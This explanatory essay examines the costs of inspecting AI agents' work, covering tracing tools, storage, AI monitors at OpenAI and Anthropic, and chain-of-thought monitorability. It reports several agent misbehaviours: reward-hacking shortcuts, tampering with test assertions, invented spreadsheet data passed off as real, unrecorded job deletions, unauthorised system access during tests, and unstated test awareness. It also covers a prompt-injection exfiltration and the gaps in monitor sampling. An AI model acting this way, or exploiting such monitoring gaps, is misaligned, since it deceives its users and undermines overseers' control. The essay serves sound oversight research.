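# The price of inspecting AI work and how much observation to buy

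## Inspectability, observation and why both have a price

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Suppose a firm's agents complete 10,000 tasks a day, including software repairs, reports and spreadsheets. The firm's staff can closely review perhaps a few dozen of these before the next 10,000 arrive. The firm still has to decide whether the work is acceptable, so it must choose how much of it to inspect, which parts, and how much to spend on inspection. Tax offices and financial auditors have long faced the same choice with human work, and they also read only part of it.

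The evaluator is the person, organisation or program that must judge the work. The computer an agent runs on can store a record, called a trace, of what the agent read, wrote, reasoned and did. A monitor is a program, usually an AI model, that reads traces and flags suspicious ones. Observation is the evaluator's act of examining some of the work or its trace. Inspectability is a property of the work, namely how cheaply and reliably an evaluator who examines it can tell good from bad. A firm can have plenty of one and little of the other. Its staff might read every page of a report whose errors no reader could spot, or never open a file that anyone could check in a minute.

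### The case for visibility

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, use "visibility" to mean information about who uses agents, and where, why and how they use them. They start from the ways people already check those they delegate to, such as employers reviewing staff performance and shareholders relying on audits of company managers. Delegating to an agent removes people from steps where they might have noticed a mistake, so the agent can take several consequential actions before anyone reacts. Testing before release cannot make up for this, because users later connect the system to new tools or retrain it, and two copies of one system can behave differently under different instructions. Some harms also surface late. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that screens job applicants, interviews them, makes the hiring decision and then assesses the people it hired,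 and a bias in that agent could persist for years.

"Visibility into AI Agents" proposes real-time monitoring, activity logs, and identifiers that show when an agent is involved. It also warns that these measures threaten privacy and could concentrate power, and it calls for further study before anyone adopts them.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, treats the same difficulty as what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts for another and knows more about its own conduct than the other does. Kolt makes visibility one of three principles for governing agents, along with inclusivity and liability, but doubts that ordinary monitoring will work for systems that make uninterpretable decisions at superhuman speed and scale. The firm with 10,000 tasks a day already has the scale problem, even if every task is perfectly legible.

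### What inspectability is not

Work can be fully logged and still be hard to inspect. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) collected 48 recordings of people and 64 of agents doing the same 16 office tasks. An average human recording contained 5,831 mouse and keyboard actions, or 981 after the researchers merged the redundant ones. Such a detailed record is almost useless to a reader until software groups the actions into steps with recognisable goals, so the researchers built software to do that. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends summarising coding agents' raw logs for daily work, because they can be too long or noisy to use directly, and keeping the full version for audits.

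Checking the final result is often an easy form of observation, but it can miss how the agent got there. The Qwen Team, which builds Alibaba's language models, makes this point in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). Software tests run against the finished state of the files, so they cannot distinguish an agent that solved the problem from one that passed by an illegitimate shortcut. On three versions of a standard coding benchmark, agents passed 28.57% of tasks by taking shortcuts. After the team screened out badly specified training tasks and added a monitor that reads the whole trace, that figure fell to 0.56%, while the share of tasks that agents solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

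Inspectability also does not require understanding a model's internal workings. Chan and colleagues distinguish visibility from explainability, which concerns why a system generated a particular output. A biologist can test a predicted protein structure in the laboratory without knowing how the network arrived at it. A researcher who could explain every computation inside a model would still have to open the original bills to check a spreadsheet's figures against them.

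### A proof, a report and a code change

A proof in a language that a computer can check is among the most inspectable kinds of work. A small program verifies each step, so the evaluator can ignore how the agent found the proof. *Intent Formalization* (2026) explains that a proof about software covers all possible inputs, while tests cover finitely many. Both depend on the specification, which states what the program should do, and a flawless proof of the wrong specification is useless. Someone must therefore read the specification and make sure that agents don't change it. In the experiments of *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* (2026), where agents prepared software for formal checking, some agents tried to modify assertions that developers had supplied. The evaluator still has much less to do, because they only need to understand and protect a short text.

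Invented data is near the other end. In one of the tasks that Wang and colleagues set, an agent had to copy figures from images of bills into a spreadsheet. It could not read the images, so it filled the spreadsheet with plausible numbers and delivered it. Its recorded reasoning did not mention the substitution. When the researchers' software summarised such traces into steps, the summaries often only restated the user's instruction. Neither the spreadsheet nor the trace showed the fault, so a reviewer would have had to check the figures against the bills to find it.

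That comparison takes minutes with five bills, but a long report can take much more work to check. In June 2026 the consulting firm KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents after UBS, the NHS and other organisations said that its claims about them were untrue (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). The report had been out for about eight months, since October 2025 (Sherman, 2026, *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations*). The organisations could see the errors at once because they knew their own affairs. Any other reader would have had to contact each of them, which made checking the same page much more work.

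Prose also adds to the work of inspection. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, describes a scientific argument as a network of claims, evidence and assumptions, which the author flattens into a sequence of paragraphs. Every reviewer and later reader then has to rebuild the network before testing any part of it. Ma proposes that authors publish the network alongside the paper, as a "blueprint" whose parts a reader can check one at a time. This takes the author extra work but reduces the work for each reader.

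Code changes fall in between. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls actions in software "unusually inspectable" because version control shows which lines changed, tests specify part of what the program should do, and a team can often undo a bad change. But suppose an agent repairs a payment page and also removes a permission check that no test covers. Every test passes, and the evaluator sees a plausible edit. More tests help little if the agent writes those too. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) points out that tests from the same AI as the code are not independent evidence, and that the user now also has to check whether the tests capture the intent.

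"Checked" can mean very different things here. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a certificate that takes little work to check, a full recomputation and a superficial plausibility check, and argues that the value of each depends on which errors it can rule out. A proof checker supplies a certificate. Going back to the bills is recomputation. Reading a report to see whether it sounds right is a plausibility check, and language models are good at producing plausible text.

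### What observation costs and what it buys

Recording an agent's work costs money for storage and creates private data that someone must protect. Reading the record takes a person's time or a monitor's computing. To keep the work readable, a developer may have to give up a faster or more capable design because it would make the agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts, hard to follow. This loss is less visible than the others, and the firm bears it even on days when nobody reads anything.

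Paying for inspection lets the firm find and correct faults, but only in the tasks someone opens. The prospect of inspection may also discourage faults, including in tasks nobody opens, if the agent or its developer responds to the risk of discovery. An inspection that finds no faults may therefore still have helped prevent them. Chan and colleagues list both benefits among the purposes of monitoring people, which narrows the gap in information, shapes incentives and triggers enforcement.

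A few symbols make the trade-offs easier to calculate. The values below describe an invented firm and are round numbers for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| a | audit rate: the share of tasks the firm inspects | the firm's choice |
| q | bad-task rate: the share of tasks that contain a serious fault or misconduct | 0.1% |
| d | detection power: the chance that an inspection of a bad task recognises it as bad | 0.9 |
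| f | false-alarm rate: the share of good tasks that an inspection wrongly flags | 1.2% |
| c | cost of one inspection | $20 for a human inspector |
| h | harm from one bad task that nobody catches | $5,000 |
| g | what the agent gains from an uncaught shortcut | left open |
| L | what the agent loses if an inspection catches it | left open |

Of the firm's 10,000 tasks a day, ten are bad and do $50,000 of harm if nobody inspects them. Inspecting every task would cost $200,000. It would catch nine of the ten on average and, if the firm acts in time, prevent $45,000 of harm. It would also flag about 120 good tasks, so only about one flag in fourteen would be correct. At these prices, it is not worth having people read everything. How much the firm should read depends on deterrence, whether cheaper inspectors are available, and whether it can guess where the bad tasks are.

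The $20 is reasonable. The freelancers whom Wang and colleagues hired charged an average of $24.79 for a whole task, while an agent built on open-source software cost $0.94 or $2.39, depending on the model. A $20 inspection would cost roughly eight to twenty times as much as the agent's work.

### Whether checking falls behind doing

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this imbalance will grow. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work.) They give every task two costs, which in words are:

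cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × delay until the truth shows ÷ expert's experience

Computing power and knowledge keep accumulating, so the cost to automate keeps falling. Nothing similar steadily lowers the cost to verify. A compiler reveals an error in milliseconds, but a bad investment may take years to show, and whoever vouched for it carries the risk until then. Experience makes experts faster, but people gain it by doing the work, and agents are taking over the junior tasks they used to learn on. Experts also charge more as they gain experience, and if their wages rise faster than their speed, the best verifier becomes the most expensive per task.

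In the model by Catalini and colleagues, automating a task is profitable when it costs less than the human wage, but safe only when the deployer is also willing to pay the cost of verifying the work. They define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that agents can affordably do minus the share that people can affordably verify. When the gap is wide, firms have a reason to deploy agents unchecked, because the firms keep the gains while others bear part of the harm. They conclude that human verification cannot grow in proportion to agents' output, which makes sampling inevitable.

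This is a model, not a measurement. The divergence is built into its equations, because computing power appears in one and not the other, and the conclusion depends on the premise that verification remains human work. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the research, describes human checking time as "fixed by biology". But in the model, better tools for observing agents, faster feedback and simulated practice for experts all lower the cost to verify. Catalini and colleagues also accept that checking is already easy in some domains, such as mathematical proof.

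AI may also reduce the effort of checking. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, offer evidence from OpenAI, where an AI reviewer reads every proposed code change. Writing a correct change often takes a broad search, they argue, while refuting one usually takes a few targeted checks. When they tested the reviewer on faults that people had already confirmed, it found a large share of the serious ones with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside OpenAI. They acknowledge that the test contains only faults humans had noticed, so it can't be used to estimate how many the reviewer and the humans both missed. Giving the reviewer less computation also hurt its performance more on AI-written code than on human-written code, and the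 writer and the reviewer are the same underlying model.

Catalini and colleagues add to their model a machine check whose cost falls as computing power grows, and the share of work that counts as verified then stays high. But if the checker misses the same errors as the worker, that share overstates how much work has really been verified. An AI inspector therefore certainly lowers c, but the firm has to test how it affects d.

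Even the saving in c depends on the kind of work. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the cost of writing false news articles with language models to the cost of fact-checking with AI agents. Checking cost between 3 and 169 times as much as writing. A false article can cite real institutions for claims that no public source confirms or refutes, whereas a code change comes with a program that the reviewer can run.

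For code itself, the evidence seems to conflict because it concerns two different jobs. OpenAI's reviewer looks for a fault, and one good counterexample is enough to reject a change. *The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen Team, holds that reliable verification has become harder than producing a solution, but there verification means checking whether the work does what the user wanted. Nobody has written down everything the user wanted, and no single test can settle whether the work achieves it. AI has greatly reduced the effort needed to find a fault in a piece of work, but vouching for the whole still takes a lot of effort.

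## What it costs to record and read an agent's work

An evaluator can only examine what a computer has recorded, so the first cost of observation is recording a trace. Engineers can put the recorder in the agent's program or in the operating system it runs on. Both options are cheap, and they differ mainly in what they fail to record.

### Recording from inside the program and from underneath

An agent alternates between sending text to a language model and running whatever tool the model's reply calls for, such as a web search or a command. Application-level tracing records these steps from inside the agent's program. Wang, Yue and colleagues built a tracer of this kind to record agents' workloads and replay them on different servers (*Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf*, 2026).

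Most agents call a language model through a few standard software libraries. XPerf wraps the library function that sends the request to record when each call started and ended, which task it belonged to, and the exact text that went in and came out. If the agent uses a popular framework, XPerf wraps its tools in the same way. A developer who wrote the agent from scratch has to add one line of code for each tool. Developers forget these lines, so XPerf reports a gap whenever a new call begins and no other call finished in the previous 20 milliseconds, because the agent was probably doing something unrecorded.

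In tests on eight agent applications, including coding and research agents, this tracing added 0.1% to the time taken to complete a user's whole task, which may involve dozens of calls to the model. The average trace took up 4.6 megabytes, and the largest, from a research agent, 27.46 megabytes. Most of that is the text of the model's inputs and outputs, which the tracer wrote to disk at 250 kilobytes a second, compared with 80 for timings and structure.

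A tracer inside the agent's program misses whatever happens outside it. When an agent runs a script, the trace shows that it ran the script, but not which files the script opened or where it sent them. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore records from the operating system. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. Some of these programs copy the messages between the agent and the model while the encryption library is handling them as plain text. Others record each time the agent, or any program it has started, launches another program, opens a file or connects to the network.

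AgentSight then infers which message led to which action from three clues: which program started which, whether the action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the model's reply, and whether a file name or command in the reply appears in the action. In one test, hidden instructions in a web page caused an agent to send out a system file. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and a second language model identified the attack from those.

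These clues fail when an action takes effect hours later, through a program that the agent did not start. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) handles such cases by giving each exchange with the model a label, which the kernel attaches to any file or network connection the agent touches. A program that later opens the file inherits the label, so an auditor can trace the program's actions back to the original exchange, though carrying the labels takes extra time.

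Both groups measured the delay on similar tasks with the coding agent Claude Code. Zheng and colleagues ran each task three times with and without their tool, and Bao and colleagues ran each task five times on a small four-core machine.

| Task | AgentSight, tested by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, tested by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe, tested by Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
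| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

Differences of a percentage point or two mean little here, because agents take a different number of steps on each run and network speed varies. AgentLoupe appeared to make compiling 0.1% faster with its labels switched off. The largest delay in the table is eight seconds on a task that took 100 seconds. If an 8% delay raised the whole cost of a task by 8%, a task at $2.39, the higher of the two agent prices in the office-work study, would cost 19 cents more.

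### Deciding what to keep

Engineers who run busy systems have long kept only some of their traces. Google's Dapper, a tracing system described in 2010, followed requests through the many machines that together answer a web search. Recording every request slowed searches by about 16%, so by default Dapper recorded only one in 1,024. It selected requests as they arrived, and every machine that handled a selected request recorded its part, so the traces were complete.

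Deciding in advance which requests to record avoids nearly all the cost of recording the others, but nobody knows at that point which requests will go wrong. At Dapper's rate of about one in a thousand, the firm with 10,000 tasks a day would keep about ten traces a day. Only ten of its daily tasks are bad, so it would keep a bad task's trace about once every hundred days.

The firm could instead record every task in temporary storage and decide what to keep when the task ends. It could keep every task that failed a test, ran unusually long or accessed a sensitive file, along with a random sample of the rest. This saves storage but not the work of recording. This method suits agents better than it suited web searches, which finish in a fraction of a second, so even a tiny recording delay is a large share of the search time. An agent's task takes minutes, much of it spent waiting for the model,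 so the same delay matters less.

The firm also cannot skip the recording and rerun a suspicious task later, because the agent may not do the same thing again. When Wang, Yue and colleagues ran a coding agent twice on identical requests, with the random seed fixed, the number of calls to the model differed by an average of 12.9 between the two runs.

Two failures at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, show why it can be useful to keep traces that nobody plans to read. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report of that name, describes how about 50,000 contractors used Claude for eleven months without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of what they would have flagged. But Anthropic had kept transcripts, so it could run a newer filter over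 them. Apart from deliberate tests, the filter flagged 62 transcripts, and the company found no evidence of worrying misuse in them.

In the other case, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started several helpers, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes the helper meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this.

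### Storage, privacy and the law

The firm's 10,000 daily tasks, at 4.6 megabytes each, produce 46 gigabytes of traces a day, or about 1.4 terabytes over thirty days. If storage costs two cents per gigabyte a month, a round figure for illustration, storing thirty days of traces costs about $28 a month, little more than one human inspection.

Privacy is a bigger concern, though it is harder to quantify. A trace contains whatever the agent read. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 52% worked with proprietary code and 49% with sensitive data. An operating-system recorder also copies messages that encryption would otherwise protect. The firm then has a second copy of its most sensitive material in one place, and has to control which people and monitors can read it.

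The longer a firm keeps its traces, the greater this exposure, but some misconduct only becomes visible over time. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because an attack may consist of many requests that each look harmless. The company had seen attackers use stolen accounts against the customers who owned them, and it caught several of these attacks only by comparing requests over time. Some customers had chosen to have Anthropic retain none of their data, and the site predicts that heavily regulated organisations will leave if they lose that option. A developer could therefore lose far more money from departing customers than it spends on storage.

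The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to log events automatically. Organisations that provide or use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Agents that only write a firm's software would usually fall outside the high-risk category. If the firm's agents did qualify, six months of traces would take up about 8.4 terabytes and cost $168 a month at the same storage price.

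### Reading by machine

Some questions about a trace can be answered without a language model. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for reading very long traces from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The tool's structural scanners extract facts already in the log, such as when the agent started a helper or how many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) it used. Its judged scanners use a language model to interpret what the agent was doing.

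Pilditch and colleagues tried Transect on a run in which an agent had to turn a research brief on a machine-learning problem into a finished paper. The main agent made 554 tool calls and started 79 sub-agents. Together they generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them in the sub-agents' work. At roughly three quarters of an English word per token, that is nearly ten million words, which would take about 650 hours to read at 250 words a minute without a break.

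The judged scanners used a list of ten research activities, including forming hypotheses, debugging and writing up. Claude Opus 4.7, which also ran the agent, chose one activity for each of the main agent's 580 outputs, reading up to three outputs on either side for context. It labeled every output five times with this list and five times with a second list specific to the project, producing 5,800 labels. Transect put the most common label for each output on a timeline, next to the structural facts, with links to the original text.

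The timeline showed a reviewer where to look. Only two of the 580 outputs counted as forming hypotheses, while writing and reviewing the manuscript used about three quarters of the tokens. Pilditch and colleagues also looked up the paper's references in public registries and could not confirm 18 of the 46, compared with 4 of 69 for a human-written paper on the same problem. A reviewer can then check just those 18 by hand, since a missing entry does not prove that the agent invented the reference.

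All five labels agreed for about 82% of outputs on each list. This agreement measures consistency rather than accuracy, because a model can make the same mistake five times. Pilditch and colleagues say that measuring accuracy would require a comparison with human experts' labels or a similar outside standard. Each output also gets only one label, so a brief hypothesis inside a long stretch of debugging may not show up. The labels describe the main agent's outputs, though most of the text came from sub-agents. Transect sorted the sub-agents by their instructions, which may not match what they did. Even after 5,800 labels, most of the 13 million tokens had not been read closely.

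*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) gives dollar costs for a different kind of machine reading. The paper's system, built at the data company Scale AI, looks for recurring faults across a whole collection of traces. One group of agents reads a sample and proposes hypotheses, such as "the code runs without errors but solves the wrong problem". Another group tests each hypothesis against every trace, and only confirmed findings go into the report.

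On two collections, an analysis cost an average of $44 and took 48 minutes, while three rival systems cost between $8 and $38. The cost depends heavily on the length of the traces and the choice of model:

| Collection of traces | Cost with Claude Opus 4.6 | Cost with GLM-5.3 Flash, a cheaper open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet tasks | $17 | $8 |
| Expert-level exam questions | $71 | $18 |
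| Long professional tasks, with about 13 times as many tool calls per trace as the spreadsheet tasks | $174 | $19 |

The cost per trace is small. In one finding about the exam questions, 94 traces make up 37.6% of the total, which implies a collection of 250. If the $71 analysis covered the same collection, it cost about 28 cents a trace, or 7 cents with the cheaper model. A human inspection at $20 costs about seventy times as much as analysis with the more expensive model. But the system looks for patterns, so it may miss a serious fault that occurs in one task out of a thousand.

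To test how useful the reports were, Manglik and colleagues also gave engineers a report and 90 minutes to improve an agent that solved 27.0% of spreadsheet tasks. Six engineers with Insights Generator reports raised this to 57.4% on average, and six with reports from a rival system raised it to 43.2%. On the long professional tasks, where the agent started at 19.4%, neither kind of report changed the score by much more than one percentage point.

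Spending more on the reading did not clearly help on these tasks either. The agent solved about 31 of 144 professional tasks before any changes. After a coding agent used the reports to improve it, with the analysis budget capped at $10, $25 or $50 a round, it solved 33 or 34. A language model rated the $50 reports well above the $10 ones, but the agent scored about the same with either. Without a cap, at about $174 a round, the agent solved 42. Each figure comes from a single trial, so a gap of a few tasks could be chance.

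### Reading by people

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, conducted in August and September 2026, 69% of developers (140 of 202) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents generate. More than half found it hard to review large changes or changes across several files, and about half found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Only 2% said reviewing agents' code was generally not difficult.

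Someone who reads only the code also misses much of what the agent did. The agent may delete data or open a file of passwords without leaving any sign in the code. About half the developers carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, but 61% of this group still often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command or accessing the internet, without looking closely. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited their agents' actions, although the measurements above suggest that a log costs very little. The obstacle is probably time rather than price, since someone who can't keep up with the code has little reason to start a log they won't have time to read.

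Reading is also tiring. The survey listed ten kinds of supervision, and 63% of developers rated at least five of them very or extremely demanding. The most demanding was understanding and reviewing code they had not written. Yet 83% said agents reduced their workload. Half of the respondents were in both groups, so agents seem to have replaced some of the writing with harder reading.

Developers reported these figures about their own habits, and the sample is not representative. Wu and colleagues recruited through social media and a paid survey platform, and kept 203 of 583 submissions. They rejected 251 because the respondents had finished implausibly fast.

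Human reading can delay work at an AI developer too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing training environments, the practice tasks its models learn from, faster than it could vet them. Software flagged the suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case, and new faults arrived faster than staff could fix them. In April the company stopped all changes to these environments for about a month, partly to clear the backlog, and flagged more than 10% of them for repair. It also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use longer.

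### How OpenAI and Anthropic divide the reading

OpenAI and Anthropic both use AI monitors to read what agents do inside the company, and both have people look at the worst cases. The companies differ in how much the monitors read.

OpenAI said in March 2026 that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most powerful models at the time, and it read everything the agent had seen and done, including the chain of thought. Other monitors, some of them older models, read the same traces. Serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes. The remaining traffic, less than 0.1%, came mainly from custom or local set-ups not yet connected to the system. To cover it, OpenAI has to do engineering work on each unusual set-up, which may cost far more per task than reading the traces.

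Anthropic reads some kinds of traffic in full and samples the rest. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for the Claude Mythos Preview model, gives the rates for most internal users. One monitor reads only the model's response, including its reasoning, and a second also reads the prompt, which contains the earlier steps of the task. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share it reads |
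|---|---|---|
| Responses with extended reasoning, from the most common agent programs | Response only | All |
| Other responses with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Response only | 5% |
| Responses that take an action, from the most common agent programs | Prompt and response | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and response | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Prompt and response | A further 0.02% |
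| Anything the response-only monitor flags | Prompt and response | All |

The cost of rereading a task's history helps to explain this arrangement. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens to the record. A monitor that reads only what is new at each step reads at most 100,000 tokens. A monitor that reads the full prompt every time reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 100,000 at the last:

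1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,050,000 tokens

That is about fifty times as much text, though a server can save some of the work by reusing its processing of the unchanged part. If the monitor reads a random quarter of the steps, the total falls to about 1.3 million tokens.

Sampling a quarter of the steps loses less than it may seem, because each prompt includes the history before it. In a task with ten actions, the monitor has a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of reading at least one, and if it reads a late one, it also sees most of what came before. Anthropic says the 25% rate covers the majority of prompts from the common agent programs because most of its agents' tasks contain many actions. The 0.2% rate for other tool use is too low to give similar coverage, and the section after next discusses what such a small sample can detect.

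Flagged items then need further review. The response-only monitor flagged 1.2% of the internal traffic it read. The monitor that also reads the prompt flagged 0.3% at first, and 1% after Anthropic let it reason before answering. A second stage discards 95% of this monitor's flags as common kinds of false alarm, leaving about one in 2,000 of the items it reads. Another tool summarises what remains and sends a researcher about 30 cases a week. Across both monitors, people review about 50 cases a week, which would be little more than one full-time job even if each took an hour.

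Filtering this heavily can also screen out incidents that people should see. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake, and the monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached a person. Anthropic thinks the second stage was probably looking for more dangerous kinds of behaviour.

Suppose the invented firm uses a monitor that reads each task for an assumed ten cents and performs as well as the human inspector in the earlier table. Screening the day's 10,000 tasks costs $1,000. The monitor flags about 129 of them, nine bad and 120 good, and paying people to check the flagged tasks costs $2,580. The total is $3,580 a day, compared with $200,000 for having people read everything.

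However, this depends on what the 1.2% measures. For the firm, it is the share of good tasks that raise a false alarm. Anthropic's figure describes monitored traffic and may refer to single responses. If so, a long task has many chances to raise a flag. With 50 responses in a task and independent flags, the chance of at least one flag would be 1 − 0.988⁵⁰, or about 45%. The firm's staff would then have to check about 4,500 tasks a day, at a cost of $90,000. In practice, flags probably cluster in the same tasks, so the real figure would be lower. But a firm whose agents work on long tasks has to measure the flag rate per task instead of budgeting from a monitor's published rate, or pay for a second filter like Anthropic's.

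The 99.9% and 25% figures cover different ranges of work, so they can't be used to grade the two companies. OpenAI's figure covers internal coding, while Anthropic's rates cover several kinds of internal use. Anthropic also has the responses from its most common agent programs read in full. In April, its system left out reinforcement learning, in which models train by trial and error, and most evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do. Training had separate monitors, and Anthropic stored the traces of all reinforcement learning and most evaluations so it could read them later.

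The sampling rates were the same in the August Risk Report, according to ai.rud.is, but Anthropic had moved the monitor that reads prompts to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. About half the tokens from common agent programs reached that monitor at some point.

By then, the thin monitoring of evaluations had become a problem. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside organisation ran the test environment and had mistakenly left it connected to the internet. On 31 August Anthropic wrote that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. It had watched some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but its software had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

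Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. For its own evaluations, it has also added a classifier that detects attempts to break out of the test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking actions costs more than reading stored traces because the monitor has to check every action before it runs, while the agent waits. A monitor that reads stored traces can check just a sample, at times when computing is cheap.

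## What it costs to keep an agent's reasoning readable

Much of what OpenAI's and Anthropic's monitors read is chain of thought. It can reveal why an agent took a step, which is often unclear from the step alone. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, describes an early test in which an older model, GPT-4o, looked for cheating by a more advanced agent on coding tasks. GPT-4o did much better with the agent's chain of thought than with only the actions and outputs. But a firm can store a complete trace and still not learn why the agent acted, because the reasoning may be missing, be illegible or leave out what drove the action.

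### Why a complete trace can be uninformative

Some customers never receive an agent's full reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which lists the controls that AI vendors offer, OpenAI gives customers summaries of its models' reasoning and withholds the original. Anthropic can return the full text or a summary, but its Mythos and Fable models omit the reasoning by default. A firm that keeps this default and logs everything it receives still has only a record of the agent's actions.

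Developers can read an agent's original reasoning, but it may not be in ordinary language. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) mentions an OpenAI report on agents that had misbehaved. OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside excerpts from the agents' reasoning, presumably because readers could not have followed the excerpts alone.

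Clear prose can also leave out something important. When Anthropic tested the behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview, it used tools that examine the model's internal activity. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* (2026) reported that, in about 29% of transcripts, these tools indicated the model suspected a test without writing this down.

Davies and Bearman list five conditions for useful monitoring. The model must need its chain of thought for complex work and write it in readable language, and the chain of thought must reflect the computation that produced the answer. A monitor must be able to catch harmful behaviour from the text, and must do so better than it could from the agent's actions alone. This last condition determines whether readability is worth keeping, because the firm can ignore the reasoning if a monitor catches just as much from the actions.

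### Measuring monitorability

An agent's reasoning is monitorable if someone reading it can work out what the agent is doing. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) uses the definition of monitorability in OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025): "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions". The property might be whether the agent cheated, which steps it took or what influenced its answer.

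To measure this, researchers need cases where they already know the truth. A common method is to add a hint, such as "I think the answer is A", to some copies of a question. If the hint changes the model's answers, the researchers know that it had an influence, and they can test whether a monitor notices this from the chain of thought. The usual score multiplies two rates:

monitorability score = share of real cases the monitor flags × share of other cases it leaves alone

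In the invented firm's symbols, this is d × (1 − f). The firm's monitor, with d at 0.9 and f at 1.2%, scores 0.89. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero. The score depends on the monitor as well as the text, so a fair comparison of two models needs the same monitor for both.

Grading the text itself is cheaper. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model score each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility, meaning whether a person can follow it. The language model also scored coverage, meaning whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the answer. Five models from 2025 earned at least 97% of the maximum for legibility and at least 95% for coverage on hard questions they had answered correctly.

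A developer can track these scores to get early warning that reasoning is becoming harder to follow. But the scores don't measure whether the text reflects what the model computed. A clear and complete argument would get full marks even if the model reached its answer some other way.

### Paying with computing and capability

In 2024, OpenAI researchers found that training a model to write readable solutions can limit its accuracy. They trained a language model to solve school mathematics problems. When they rewarded only correct answers, people found the solutions harder to check. When they also rewarded solutions that a smaller model could verify, people could check them more easily, but the larger model's accuracy improved less. The researchers graded the solution that the user reads. In later reasoning models, developers mostly rewarded the final answer and did not grade the chain of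 thought that precedes it.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why this ungraded text is often readable anyway. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which can do only a limited number of calculations in sequence before producing the next token. For anything longer, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Because it learned from human writing, it tends to write them in human language. On easier tasks it often writes out its reasoning without needing to, but Korbak and colleagues consider this tendency less dependable.

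A design called recurrent depth lets a network repeat some of its internal steps, which can reduce its need for written notes. Davies and Bearman think moving reasoning out of the text could bring significant gains in efficiency and capability. A developer that keeps the reasoning in the text would give up any such gains.

Keeping reasoning readable can also take more computing. *Monitoring Monitorability* identified the length of the reasoning as an important influence on monitorability and described how a developer could replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. Suppose the large model writes 2,000 tokens for a task at $20 per million, while the smaller one needs 12,000 tokens at $5 per million to do equally well. The reasoning then costs 6 cents instead of 4. A monitor that costs $2 per million tokens must read six times as much, which raises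 its cost from 0.4 cents to 2.4. The total nearly doubles, from 4.4 cents to 8.4. These prices are invented, but they show that the cost of monitoring can grow faster than the cost of reasoning.

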